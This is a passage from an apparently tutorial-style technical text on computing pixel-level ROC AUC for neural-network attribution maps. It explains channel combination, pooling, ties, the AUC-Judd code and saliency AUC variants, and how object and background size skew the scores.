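| Pixel | Channel values | Mean | Maximum | Largest absolute value | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object pixel A | 6, −5, −1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 4.55 |
| Object pixel B | −5, −4, 0 | −3 | 0 | 5 | 3.70 |
| Background pixel | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Pixel AUC** | | **0** | **0.5** | **1** | **1** |

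The same attributions can score anything from 0 to 1, depending on how the channels are combined. The mean ranks pixel A low because its positive and negative channels cancel, and the maximum ranks pixel B low because it has no positive channel. Adding the channels ranks pixels in the same order as averaging them, so it has the same problem.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), which introduces a benchmark with object masks, lists six ways to combine channels and four variants that first set negative values to zero. With this many choices, a published pixel AUC is hard to reproduce unless the paper states which option it used. This problem doesn't arise with greyscale images because they have only one channel.

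### Smoothing and enlarging maps

Smoothing replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, which can greatly raise the score of a grainy map. For example, if the pixels of a large object alternate between 10 and 0 and every background pixel is 4, half of the object pixels are above the background and half are below it, so the score is 0.5. After smoothing, the pixels inside the object are about 5, and the score rises to nearly 1.

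Smoothing can also spread high values beyond the object. Replacing each pixel's value in the 16-pixel example with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours lowers the score from 0.917 to 0.802. Because the object is only two pixels wide, the average for every object pixel includes some background, and the average for many background pixels includes part of the object.

Coarse maps lose detail in a similar way. Suppose a method divides the 4 by 4 image into four 2 by 2 blocks and gives each block a single value. Each block contains one object pixel and three background pixels, so the object and background pixels have the same mix of values, and the score is 0.5 whatever the four values are. Enlarging the map with bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring blocks, does not recover the lost detail. If the block values are averages of the original map, PyTorch's default bilinear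 interpolation gives a score of 0.521.

Cedro and Chlebus enlarge Grad-CAM maps by bilinear interpolation. For another method, which shuffles parts of the image between examples, they divide each 224 by 224 image into 196 patches and give all 256 pixels in a patch the same value. In their chest X-rays of patients with air around a lung, the average mask covers 709 pixels, less than the area of three patches. On such images, the patch size limits how closely a map can follow the mask's outline, however well the method identifies the right area.

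Researchers usually set a Grad-CAM map's negative values to zero before enlarging it, which can create many ties. In one experiment in *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026), this step left between 6% and 50% of an image's pixels at exactly zero.

### Averaging over images

A study usually reports one score for a whole set of images. It can compute an AUC for each image and average them, or pool the pixels from all the images and compute a single AUC. The two methods can give very different scores.

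Suppose two images have the same size and equally large objects. In the first, every object pixel has the value 0.9 and every background pixel 0.5. In the second, the values are 0.4 and 0.1. Each image scores 1, so the average is 1. When the pixels of both images are pooled, the object pixels from the second image (0.4) rank below the background pixels from the first (0.5). These make up a quarter of all object-background pairs, so the pooled score is 0.75.

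Rescaling individual maps can change the pooled score, even though it never changes the per-image scores. Dividing each map by its maximum gives values of 1 and 0.56 for the first image and 1 and 0.25 for the second, which raises the pooled score to 1.

Pooling can also give useless maps a high score. Suppose one map is 1 everywhere, on an image with 90 object pixels and 10 background pixels, and another is 0 everywhere, on an image with 10 object pixels and 90 background pixels. Each map scores 0.5 on its own because it is constant. When the pixels are pooled, 90% of the object pixels but only 10% of the background pixels have the value 1, so the score is 0.9.

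The problem grows with the number of images. With 100 images of equal size and equally large objects, only 1% of the pooled pairs compare two pixels from the same image. The other 99% compare pixels from different images, and most attribution methods do not guarantee that values are comparable between images.

Pooling pixels from all images suits defect detection, where a factory may want a single cut-off for every product and values must therefore be comparable between images. Pooling also lets flawless products, which have no score of their own, count as extra background. An older version of Anomalib, a library for detecting such defects, collects the flattened pixels from each batch and computes one ROC curve at the end. For attribution maps, averaging per-image scores is usually better. InterpretDL, a toolkit for explaining models, has a scoring function that takes one map and one mask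 at a time.

### Uncertainty comes from the number of images

Hanley and McNeil also give a formula for the standard error of the area, which measures how much the area would vary between samples. The standard error is 0.032 for their 109 scans. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, as scans of different patients are.

Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same feature and have similar attributions, especially in a smoothed or enlarged map, so they are not independent observations. Twenty images of 224 by 224 pixels contain about a million pixels. If a tenth of them are object pixels and the pooled area is 0.9, a formula that assumes independent pixels gives a standard error of about 0.0007. If the per-image scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their mean is 0.15 / √20, or 0.034, which is about 50 times larger. The larger figure is the relevant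 one for predicting how the method will do on new images.

Bin Zaqy and Bent had this problem with a different pixel-based measure. They studied networks that predict angles, and tested whether removing a pixel moved the prediction in the direction its attribution implied. For one method they removed 100 pixels, one at a time, from each of 743 images, which made 74,300 tests. Some networks scored only 0.52 to 0.53, where chance is 0.5. If the tests were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.004, and these scores would look clearly better than chance. They instead used the number of images as an approximate sample size. That gives a margin of about 0.036, so they could not distinguish the scores from chance.

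For pixel AUC, a simple approach is to compute one score per image and then use a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new set of images at random, with repeats allowed, to measure how much the average score varies across draws. A comparison of two methods should keep both scores for an image together, because some images are harder for every method. If several images come from the same patient, the bootstrap should draw patients instead of images.

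Resampling images does not capture differences between training runs. Bin Zaqy and Bent trained the same gaze-estimation network five times from different random starting points and compared two attribution methods on each. When they removed the top 10% of pixels, the interval based on differences between the five networks was about six times wider than the one from resampling images. The image-based interval is enough for a claim about a single trained model, but a claim that one method works better for a type of network also requires several training runs.

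## How AUC-Judd is computed and how it differs

AUC-Judd is a version of the area under the ROC curve that eye-tracking researchers designed for a few hundred gaze points. When the positives are the thousands of pixels in an object mask, the score is almost identical to pixel AUC. The two can differ noticeably if there are few positives, or if the noise that AUC-Judd adds to the map is large compared with the map's values.

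### Predicting where people look

In its original use, AUC-Judd measures how well a map predicts fixations, with fixated pixels as positives and all other pixels as negatives. Judd, Durand and Torralba (2012), in *A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency to Predict Human Fixations*, introduced a widely used test set for this task, now called MIT300, which contains 300 photographs and the gaze of 39 people.

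Nearly every pixel in fixation data is a negative. MIT300 photographs are at most 1,024 pixels on the longer side and usually 768 on the other. In a 1,024 × 768 image, 200 fixations cover about 0.025% of the pixels.

Fixations are also only a sample of where people look. A pixel beside a fixated one counts as a negative, although another viewer might well look there. A smooth map gives neighbouring pixels similar values, so it cannot completely separate fixated pixels from the rest, and it scores below 1. An object mask, by contrast, labels every pixel, and a map that matches it exactly scores 1.

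### The published code

Tilke Judd wrote the MATLAB function for AUC-Judd in 2009, and Zoya Bylinskii updated it in 2014. The function is part of the code for the MIT Saliency Benchmark, which ranked models of human gaze. A Chinese-language tutorial, *显著性检测模型评价指标(一)*, reprints it in full. These are its steps, in order:

```
function auc_judd(map, fixations):
    resize map to the size of fixations, if they differ
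    map = map + random noise between 0 and 0.0000001
    map = (map - min(map)) / (max(map) - min(map))

    P = number of positive pixels
    N = number of all other pixels
    thresholds = map values at the positive pixels, highest first

    points = [(0, 0)]
    for i = 1 to P:
        above = number of pixels with value >= thresholds[i]
        TPR = i / P
        FPR = (above - i) / N
        add (FPR, TPR) to points
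    add (1, 1) to points
    return area under points by the trapezoid rule
```

The main difference from pixel AUC is the choice of thresholds. Pixel AUC uses every distinct value in the map, while AUC-Judd uses only the values at the positive pixels. In the 16-pixel example those are 16, 15, 13 and 10, which give these points:

| Threshold | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0 |
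| 15 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 13 | 0.75 | 1/12 |
| 10 | 1 | 3/12 |
| end | 1 | 1 |

Ignoring the noise, which is far too small to reorder these values, the trapezoid rule gives

(1/12) × (0.50 + 0.75)/2 + (2/12) × (0.75 + 1)/2 + (9/12) × 1 = 45.5/48 = 0.948.

The pixel AUC of the same map is 44/48, or 0.917.

Bylinskii and colleagues describe the calculation differently from the code in two places. In their appendix, every distinct map value is a threshold, which would give 0.917 in the example. In their main text, they divide the false positives by the total number of pixels, while the code and one of their figure captions use the number of unfixated pixels. The choice of denominator has almost no effect with 200 fixations in an image, but it can matter with a mask. The example would score 0.961 if a program divided by all the pixels but still ended the curve at (1, 1).

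The function also rescans the whole map for each positive pixel, so a mask covering 40% of a 1,024 by 768 image would require about 250 billion comparisons.

### How far AUC-Judd exceeds pixel AUC

From one positive pixel to the next, the full ROC curve moves right once for each background pixel in between, then up by 1/P. AUC-Judd has no thresholds at those background pixels, so it joins the two ends with a straight line. The line lies above these steps and adds a triangle to the area under the curve.

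Let fᵢ be the FPR at the i-th positive pixel, with f₀ = 0. The triangle before that pixel is fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁ wide and 1/P high, so its area is (fᵢ − fᵢ₋₁) / 2P. When the triangles are added together, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

AUC-Judd − pixel AUC = f_P / 2P,

where f_P is the FPR at the lowest-ranked positive pixel. After that pixel both curves run along the top of the plot, so nothing more is added. In the example f_P is 0.25 and P is 4, and the gap is 0.25/8, or 0.031. The formula assumes that no values are tied.

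Since f_P cannot exceed 1, the gap is at most 1/(2P). For a random map, on average P/(P + 1) of the negatives rank above the lowest of the P positives, so the average AUC-Judd is 0.5 + 1/(2P + 2) rather than 0.5.

| Positive pixels | Largest possible gap | Average score of a random map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.750 |
| 5 (one viewer's fixations) | 0.1 | 0.583 |
| 200 (all viewers of an MIT300 image) | 0.0025 | 0.502 |
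| 709 (average mask in Cedro and Chlebus's X-rays) | 0.0007 | 0.501 |
| 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.500 |

With a single positive pixel, AUC-Judd cannot fall below 0.5, even if that pixel has the lowest value in the map. For ordinary object masks, AUC-Judd and pixel AUC differ too little to matter, so a paper that reports AUC-Judd against masks is effectively reporting pixel AUC.

Coarse grids are an exception. The gap can reach 0.125 when a map has one entry per patch and the object covers four patches. It can also be large for a time series in which the pattern lasts only a few time points. The gap varies between methods on the same image because it depends on where each method ranks its worst object pixel. In the four-patch example, AUC-Judd adds the full 0.125 to the score of a method that ranks one object patch last, but adds nothing to the score of a perfect map. AUC-Judd can therefore narrow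 the difference between a good map and a poor one.

### Why the code adds noise

The code uses i as the number of positive pixels at or above the i-th threshold. When positive pixels are tied, the true number can be larger. The code then subtracts too few positives from the total number of pixels at or above the threshold, and counts the extra positives as false positives.

Suppose clipping sets every value below 14 in the example to zero. Two object pixels are now tied with 11 background pixels, and the pixel AUC, with half credit for ties, is 35/48, or 0.729. Without noise, the third threshold is zero, and all 16 pixels are at or above it. The code subtracts 3 and gets 13 false positives, although there are only 12 background pixels. The FPR is an impossible 13/12, and the final score is 0.604.

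The problem is worst for a constant map. In the 16-pixel example, the code counts 15 false positives at the first threshold and computes an FPR of 1.25. The curve goes past the right edge of the plot and then turns back, so the later strips have negative width. They cancel the first strip exactly, giving an area of 0 instead of 0.5. With a 5,000-pixel mask on a 224 by 224 image, the area would be −0.055.

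The published function avoids this result even with the noise turned off, because its rescaling step divides zero by zero on a constant map and the function returns NaN. But at least one altered copy online has both the noise and the rescaling commented out, so it can return 0 or a negative area for a constant map.

Adding noise puts tied pixels in a random order. A positive pixel then beats a tied negative about half the time, so the average score matches the one obtained by giving ties half credit, apart from the small gap derived above, but scores still vary between runs. For a constant map, the standard deviation between runs is about 0.02 with 200 fixations on a 1,024 by 768 image, and about 0.004 with the 5,000-pixel mask. A fixed random seed makes the score reproducible, but grouping the tied values removes the randomness.

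*Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (Jia and Bruce, 2020) tested the effect of ties on a map with only the values 0, 0.5 and 1. The map scored 0.573 with the ties left in place and 0.774 when random noise broke them. Breaking ties smoothly, by blurring with a Gaussian about a quarter as wide as the image's shorter side, raised the score to 0.790. The blur ranks tied pixels near high values above tied pixels farther away.

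Jia and Bruce argue that the smooth version gives a more meaningful order because random noise can disturb the original ranking. Its drawback for comparing attribution methods is that the extra 0.016 comes from an assumption that important pixels are close together, not from the method that produced the map, which never ranked those pixels. Giving half credit for ties doesn't add this assumption.

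### When the noise scrambles a map

The noise can also change the order of pixels that are not tied. The code adds it before rescaling, so it can be as large as 10⁻⁷ whatever the range of the map. According to a comment in the code, "jittering breaks the ordering in the small values", and the noise is best left out for maps that are already smooth.

Raw gradients can be this small. When a classifier is almost certain of its answer, changing a pixel hardly affects the probability, so the gradients of that probability are close to zero. If the 16-pixel map is multiplied by 10⁻⁹, its values run from 10⁻⁹ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸, well below the maximum noise. The noise then removes most of the map's information before the code computes any thresholds, and on average the object pixel has the higher value in only 56% of the pairs, down from 92%.

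The noise may also reorder many background pixels in maps whose values add up to 1, because each pixel has a very small value. On a 1,024 by 768 image, the average is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, so the noise can reach 8% of the average.

Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 before calling the function largely prevents the problem. The noise then affects only pixels whose values differ by less than a ten-millionth of the map's range. The noise may still matter for a map with a few very large values, since rescaling squeezes the others together near zero.

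The opposite problem can occur with large values stored in single precision, which has about seven significant digits. Adding 10⁻⁷ to 16 has no effect, so pixels tied at 16 stay tied. Most ties in attribution maps are at zero, where single precision can represent the noise.

### Which pixels count as negatives

Researchers also use several other versions of AUC for fixations, which differ mainly in the locations they use as negatives. They don't always say which version they mean. One gaze-prediction contest listed a metric simply as "AUC", and Peggy (2019) asked in the *SALICON Saliency Prediction Challenge (LSUN 2017) Forum* which version it was. The reply was that this metric and the contest's shuffled AUC were both based on AUC-Borji.

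AUC-Borji, named after Ali Borji, randomly samples as many negatives as there are positives, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. Bylinskii and colleagues describe sampling from all image pixels, while Jia and Bruce define the sample as coming only from unfixated ones. This makes almost no difference for fixations, but with a large object mask, sampling from all pixels could include many object pixels among the negatives.

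AUC-Borji also uses fixed thresholds at steps of 0.1 after rescaling, which makes it sensitive to outliers. Suppose the highest object pixel in the 16-pixel example rises from 16 to 1,600. The pixels keep the same order, so pixel AUC and AUC-Judd do not change. But after rescaling, every other pixel is below 0.01. The thresholds from 1 down to 0.1 all highlight the same single pixel, and the threshold at 0 highlights the whole image. With the 12 background pixels as negatives, the area is only 0.625. Attribution maps often have a few extreme values, so AUC-Borji is a poor choice for them.

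Shuffled AUC takes its negatives from places where people looked in other images. People tend to look near the centre of a photograph, partly because photographers put interesting things there. A map that highlights only the centre captures as many fixations from other images as from the current one, so it scores about 0.5. The standard MATLAB code draws the negatives from ten other images, again repeats the draw 100 times, and uses the same steps of 0.1.

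Shuffled AUC can overcorrect. If people looked at the centre of an image, the positives and negatives lie in the same area, so even a correct map may score near 0.5. Jia and Bruce point out that shuffled AUC can favour maps that highlight the edges. Their alternative, Farthest-Neighbor AUC, takes negatives from the images whose fixation patterns are least like the current image's, so that fewer negatives fall where people looked.

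With object masks, the equivalent of shuffled AUC would use the object pixels of other images as negatives, to test whether a map finds this particular object or just the usual position of objects. Overlap is a much bigger problem than with fixations, because the standard code does not remove negatives that are also positives in the current image. If half of the negatives fell inside the current object, a map with one value on the object and a lower one elsewhere would score only 0.75.

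Users can also easily supply the wrong negatives by accident. The blog post *显著性检测(saliency detection)评价指标之sAUC(shuffled AUC)的Matlab代码实现* includes a copy of the code and a script that runs it. The script passes a greyscale version of the current image's own fixation map where the function expects fixations from other images. The negatives then come from the area around the current fixations and can include the fixations themselves, so the result is not a shuffled AUC.

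### Counting every pixel as a negative

The MIT/Tübingen Saliency Benchmark, the successor to the MIT benchmark, counts every pixel as a negative, including the fixated ones. Its maintainers consider this more principled when there are many fixations. In AUC-Judd, each new fixation removes a pixel from the negatives, so with enough viewers only the places that nobody looked at would remain. The newer benchmark's code also handles ties directly, so it needs no added noise, and a constant map scores 0.5.

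The effect on a mask follows from the pair interpretation. A randomly chosen negative is a background pixel with probability 1 − π, where π is the object share. The object pixel then wins with probability equal to the pixel AUC. With probability π the "negative" is itself an object pixel, and two randomly chosen object pixels are equally likely to win. The score is therefore

(1 − π) × AUC + π/2.

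With 200 fixations on a large image, π is about 0.00025 and the change is negligible. In the 16-pixel example, π is 0.25 and the score falls from 0.917 to 0.8125. For an object that fills 40% of the image, a perfect map scores only 0.80 and the worst possible map scores 0.20, so the range of scores narrows around 0.5.

Someone who has used this version on masks by mistake can recover the pixel AUC by subtracting π/2 from the score and dividing the result by 1 − π. They have to do this separately for each image because π varies between images.

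| Version | Negatives | Thresholds | Tied values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel AUC | All background pixels | Every distinct map value | Half credit |
| AUC-Judd | All pixels that are not positives | Values at the positive pixels | Random order |
| AUC-Borji | Random sample of pixels | Steps of 0.1 | Half credit |
| Shuffled AUC | Fixations from other images | Steps of 0.1 | Half credit |
| MIT/Tübingen AUC | All pixels, including positives | Equivalent to every distinct value | Half credit |

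AUC-Borji and shuffled AUC also give half credit to unequal values that fall within the same step, which is why the outlier lowers the score so much.

### What counts as a good score for gaze

Bylinskii and colleagues scored several simple maps on MIT300. These are the averages under AUC-Judd and shuffled AUC:

| Map | AUC-Judd | Shuffled AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit for human viewers | 0.92 | 0.81 |
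| One viewer's fixations, blurred | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Centre prior (high in the middle, low at the edges) | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Fixation map from another image | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Constant map | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The centre prior contains no information about the image except its shape, yet its AUC-Judd is only 0.02 below that of a map made from one person's gaze at the same image. The fixation map from an unrelated photograph also scores well above 0.5. Both the centre prior and the unrelated map score near chance on shuffled AUC, which still distinguishes that person's map from them.

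The centre can be an even stronger predictor on other data. For CAT2000, another eye-tracking dataset, the MIT/Tübingen benchmark's table *results CAT2000* gives an AUC of 0.8445 for a map of where people looked in the other images. Judd and colleagues' 2009 model, which analyses the image itself, scores 0.8430.

The human limit of 0.92 is an extrapolation to infinitely many viewers. Bylinskii and colleagues used the fixations of one group of viewers to predict those of another group of equal size, with 1 to 19 viewers per group. They then fitted a curve to the scores and estimated where it would level off, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.91 to 0.93. Judd, Durand and Torralba had earlier fitted a curve that levels off at 0.922, in *Supplemental Material for A Benchmark of Computational Models of Saliency*. Their curve rises from about 0.85 for one viewer to only about 0.89 for 19.

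The difference between that starting value and the 0.80 in the table may come partly from the straight lines AUC-Judd draws between points on the curve. When one person predicts one other person, there are only four to six positives, and the triangles under these lines can add up to about 0.1. The triangles add almost nothing when one person predicts the other 38, because there are nearly 200 positives.

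Bylinskii and colleagues also use the human limit to scale losses, dividing each drop in score by the distance between that limit and chance. In their test that erased parts of a fixation map, removing 75% of the above-average pixels produced a loss of (0.92 − 0.67) / (0.92 − 0.50), or 60%. Removing 25% and 50% produced losses of 17% and 36%. The correlation between the map and the blurred fixations fell by similar amounts.

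These losses would probably be much larger without ties. The erased pixels have a value of zero, so if most of the background is also zero, fixations on the erased pixels still get about half credit. If 75% of the fixations get half credit and the rest get full credit, the score is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25, or 0.625, which is close to the reported 0.67. If every background pixel had a small positive value instead, the erased fixations would rank last and the score would be around 0.25. The score of an attribution map that misses part of an object can vary in the same way, depending on whether the map's background is exactly zero or only close to zero.

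### Comparing explanation maps with human gaze

The malaria study described earlier applied AUC-Judd to object masks. Recent work on explanations also uses it to compare maps with gaze. *There is More to Attention* does this for vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch attends to the others. The test images show historic buildings in Mexico, and 284 of them have gaze data from people who were trying to identify the architectural style.

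The paper's own method, RFEM-Class, had the highest average AUC at 0.807. SAW, an older attention-based method, scored 0.788, and Grad-CAM was last with 0.573. Scores varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 0.138 for RFEM-Class and 0.124 for SAW. If all 284 images contributed and the two sets of scores were independent, the difference of 0.019 would be only about 1.7 standard errors. A paired test on the same images could be more precise. Grad-CAM's deficit is far too large to attribute to sampling error.

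RFEM-Class's score may depend more on how ties are treated than the scores of methods with continuous values do. A transformer has several attention heads, each with its own attention map. RFEM-Class keeps only unusually high attention values, turns each head's map into zeros and ones, and adds the maps together with weights. All patches that no head selects are therefore tied at zero.

*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) compares average human gaze with risk heatmaps from GPT-4o. The mean AUC-Judd was 0.806, with a standard deviation of 0.076. The paper compares this with the chance level of 0.5, but a centre prior would be a more demanding baseline. The MIT300 centre prior scored 0.78 on different photographs, so that score cannot be used to estimate how much of GPT-4o's score a central bias would explain.

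Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) report both AUC-Judd and shuffled AUC in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*. They trained four captioning models, combining two types of image encoder with two types of text decoder, and compared the models' attention on 200 images with the gaze of 49 people. Some participants described the whole scene, while others described what one person in the image was paying attention to.

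Christian and colleagues averaged the participants' gaze into a smooth map for each image and labelled the top 5% of pixels as positives, instead of using individual fixations. On a 256 by 256 map this gives about 3,277 positive pixels, so AUC-Judd exceeds pixel AUC by at most 0.00015. They define AUC-Judd as the probability that a positive pixel outranks another pixel in the same image, which is the definition of pixel AUC.

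For shuffled AUC, the comparison pixels came from the most-viewed regions of all the images in the task. An LSTM decoder, the older type, matched human gaze better than a Transformer decoder with the same encoder. It did so in both tasks under AUC-Judd, shuffled AUC and three other measures, so a general preference for the centre is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Changing the 5% cut-off would change the scores. A larger cut-off would add pixels that people looked at less, which are harder for a map to separate from the rest. But the same cut-off applies to every image, so the positives always cover the same share of the picture. Object masks vary in size, since one object may fill half of a photograph and another only a few hundred pixels.

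## How object size and background size affect the score

Adding background pixels to an image changes the pixel AUC only if they are easier or harder to rank below the object than the background already there. Researchers often say that class imbalance, where background pixels far outnumber object pixels, inflates the AUC. *A Structured Benchmark for Text-Guided Anomaly Detection* (2026), for instance, warns that the large population of normal pixels dominates the score. These descriptions point to a real problem but are imprecise, because imbalance alone does not change the AUC.

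### Equal, easy and hard background

The 16-pixel example has 12 background pixels. If 108 more are added, the effect on the AUC depends on where the new pixels rank, as the table shows. The table also lists average precision, the mean of the precision values reached at each object pixel as the threshold falls.

| Added background | Pairs in the right order | Pixel AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
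| None | 44 of 48 | 0.917 | 0.830 |
| Nine more copies of each background pixel | 440 of 480 | 0.917 | 0.587 |
| 108 pixels below all the others | 476 of 480 | 0.992 | 0.830 |
| 108 pixels above all the others | 44 of 480 | 0.092 | 0.022 |

Adding nine more copies of each background pixel leaves the area at 0.917, because every object pixel still outranks the same fraction of the background. Adding the same number of background pixels at the bottom of the ranking instead raises the area to 0.992, because the same four wrongly ordered pairs are now a smaller fraction of the total.

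In general, suppose the area is A, the new pixels make up a fraction w of the enlarged background, and object pixels win a fraction B of their comparisons with the new pixels. The new area is

(1 − w) × A + w × B.

For the bottom-ranked pixels, w is 0.9 and B is 1, so the score is 0.1 × 0.917 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.992. If B equals A, the score is A for any w.

Unlike AUC, average precision falls when the extra background is as hard to separate from the object as the original background, and stays the same when the extra pixels all rank last.

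McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, write the area under the ROC curve as 1 minus the average FPR with the threshold set at each positive's score. In the original example, the FPRs at the four object pixels are 0, 0, 1/12 and 3/12, which average 1/12, so the area is 11/12, or 0.917. Unlike the corresponding formula for the precision-recall curve, this one does not include the proportion of positives.

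Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, of which 1%, 10% or 50% were positive. Over 1,000 repetitions, each classifier's median ROC area was the same at all three proportions, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a single example in which reducing the positives from 50% to 5% left the ROC area at 0.934 but lowered average precision from 0.918 to 0.463.

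These results are exact only for very large samples, as *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) points out. With few positives, the area is still right on average but varies more by chance.

Richardson and colleagues trace the belief that imbalance inflates the AUC to an aside in a much-cited paper by Davis and Goadrich. The aside offered the intuition that a large change in the number of false positives can change the FPR only slightly, but no experiment to support it.

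Richardson and colleagues drew all the negatives in their simulations from the same distribution, so extra negatives were always as hard as the others. This assumption often doesn't hold for images. In a photograph, the grass around a cow's legs is much more likely to have high attribution than an empty sky, so a picture with more sky tends to give a higher score.

Medical scans can contain a lot of background that is easy to rank low. In *BMAD*, a benchmark for finding abnormalities in medical images, Bao, Sun and colleagues (2023) warn that the mostly black backgrounds of their brain and liver scans bias the results. Suppose black pixels made up 80% of the background in a liver scan and a map gave them its lowest values. Even if the map ranked the pixels inside the liver at random, it would score 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 = 0.90.

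Ecologists have the same problem when they predict where a species can live. They score a prediction by whether places with recorded sightings rank above places without them. *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* describes an earlier finding that adding places far from any sighting raises the AUC. *Do climate envelope models transfer?*, a study of dung beetles in South Africa and Australia, also notes that the score depends on the extent of the study region. For example, including the Arctic in the study region would make a predicted range for a tropical beetle look more accurate.

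### The same error rates on small and large objects

Two-value maps make the effect of object size easy to calculate, because their area is (1 + TPR − FPR) / 2. Suppose a map of a 224 by 224 image highlights 90% of the object and 5% of the background. The pixel AUC is (1 + 0.9 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.925 for an object of any size, but precision and IoU vary greatly:

| Object share | Object pixels highlighted | Background pixels highlighted | Pixel AUC | Precision | IoU |
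|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 452 | 2,484 | 0.925 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 4,516 | 2,258 | 0.925 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 13,548 | 1,756 | 0.925 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

Most of the highlighted area is on the object when the object covers 30% of the image, but about 85% of it is outside the object when the object covers only 1%. A person looking at the heatmap for the smaller object would probably call it a poor explanation.

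To reach a precision of 0.89 on the 1% object, the map would have to highlight about 59 background pixels instead of 2,484. This would remove nearly 98% of the false highlights, but the pixel AUC would rise by only 0.024, to 0.949. The FPR compares false highlights with the whole background, while a viewer is more likely to compare them with the object. *GaugeDefect* (2026), a paper on flaws in manufactured surfaces, similarly says that the ROC area can be less sensitive to how well a map locates small and thin defects.

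### Highlights that are too wide

Suppose a map highlights a square that contains a square object and is three times as wide. The highlight has nine times the object's area, so precision is 1/9, or 0.11, whatever the object's size. The TPR is 1. The part of the highlight outside the object covers 8π of the image, where π is the object's share of the image, so the FPR is 8π / (1 − π) and the pixel AUC is 1 − 4π / (1 − π).

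| Object share | FPR | Pixel AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.008 | 0.996 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.960 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 0.421 | 0.789 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.889 | 0.556 | 0.11 |

An error of the same size relative to the object gives a nearly perfect score when the object is small and a score close to chance when it is larger. A disc with three times the radius of a round object gives the same scores, as long as the disc fits inside the image. It would not fit if the object covered 10% of a square image.

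Highlights in coarse maps are often much larger than a small object. For example, a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid divides a 224 by 224 image into cells of 1,024 pixels. If the map highlights a single cell that contains an entire 100-pixel object, fewer than 10% of the highlighted pixels are on the object, but the pixel AUC is 0.991. A finer map that highlighted exactly the object would score 1, which is only 0.009 higher.

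*On Pixel-Level Performance Assessment in Anomaly Detection* (Rafiei, Breckon and Iosifidis, 2023) shows a real map that covers almost all of a defect in a manufactured product, along with a considerable area of undamaged surface. The ROC area is still high because the total undamaged surface is so large that the FPR stays low while the TPR rises.

### Highlights that cover only part of the object

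A classifier may recognise a dog mainly by its face. Suppose the dog fills much of the image, and the map highlights one fifth of the dog and none of the background. The TPR is 0.2 and the FPR is 0, so the pixel AUC is 0.60. The oversized square around a 1% object scores far higher, at 0.96, even though eight of every nine highlighted pixels are on the background.

The formula for this case does not contain the object share, but the object's size still affects the score if the highlight does not grow with it. A 1,000-pixel highlight scores 1 if it exactly covers a 1,000-pixel object. Inside an object of 5,000 pixels it scores 0.60, and inside one of 20,000 pixels it scores 0.525.

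Much of this score comes from ties, as with other two-value maps. If the rest of the dog had values slightly above those of the whole background, the score would be 1. If its values were slightly below, the score would be 0.20, although the two maps might look the same on a heatmap.

### Cropping and padding

Cropping or padding an image can change the score even if no value in the original map changes. For example, the oversized square around the 10% object scores 0.556. Adding a blank border that doubles the image's width and height increases the background from 0.9 to 3.9 times the area of the original image. If the map is low everywhere in the border, the FPR falls from 0.889 to 0.205 and the score rises to 0.897, while precision stays at 0.11.

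Cropping out background can lower the score. The oversized square around the 1% object scores 0.960. Cropping the image to the central half of its width and height, with the square still inside, raises the FPR from 0.081 to 0.333 and lowers the score to 0.833. Cropping to the edge of the highlight leaves every pixel with the same value, so the score is 0.5.

In these examples, the finished map and the mask are cropped or padded together. Cropping or padding the image before the model processes it may also change the map, and the effect of that change on the score is hard to separate from the effect of background size.

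Two common steps, padding rectangular photographs to make them square and cropping images to the centre, can change the amount of background in this way. Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues (2024), in *AUPIMO*, recommend against cropping when testing methods that locate defects, because a central crop relies on prior knowledge that the objects are centred. They also advise enlarging the maps and scoring them at the full resolution of the annotations. If two studies of the same images follow a consistent rule of this kind, they will use the same amount of background.

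### Averages over objects of different sizes

The mix of object sizes in a dataset can determine which method has the higher average score. Suppose method A always highlights a square three times as wide as the object, while method B highlights half of each object and nothing else. Method A scores 0.960 on objects that cover 1% of the image and 0.556 on objects that cover 10%. Method B scores 0.75 on both.

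| Images in the dataset | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% with 1% objects, 20% with 10% objects | 0.879 | 0.750 |
| 20% with 1% objects, 80% with 10% objects | 0.636 | 0.750 |

Both methods behave the same way in the two datasets, but their ranking reverses. A difference in average scores between two datasets is just as hard to interpret, because one may contain smaller objects. A study can reveal such a difference in object size by reporting the distribution of how much of each image the object covers, along with separate average scores for small, medium and large objects.

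Pooling the pixels from all the images also makes the score depend on defect size. Bertoldo and colleagues point out that the pooled TPR is an average of the defects' TPRs, weighted by area. If one image has a defect of 10,000 pixels and another has one of 100, a method that highlights all of the large defect and nothing else has a pooled TPR of 0.99. Its pooled AUC is 0.995, although it missed the small defect completely. Averaging the two images' AUCs, 1 and 0.5, gives 0.75.

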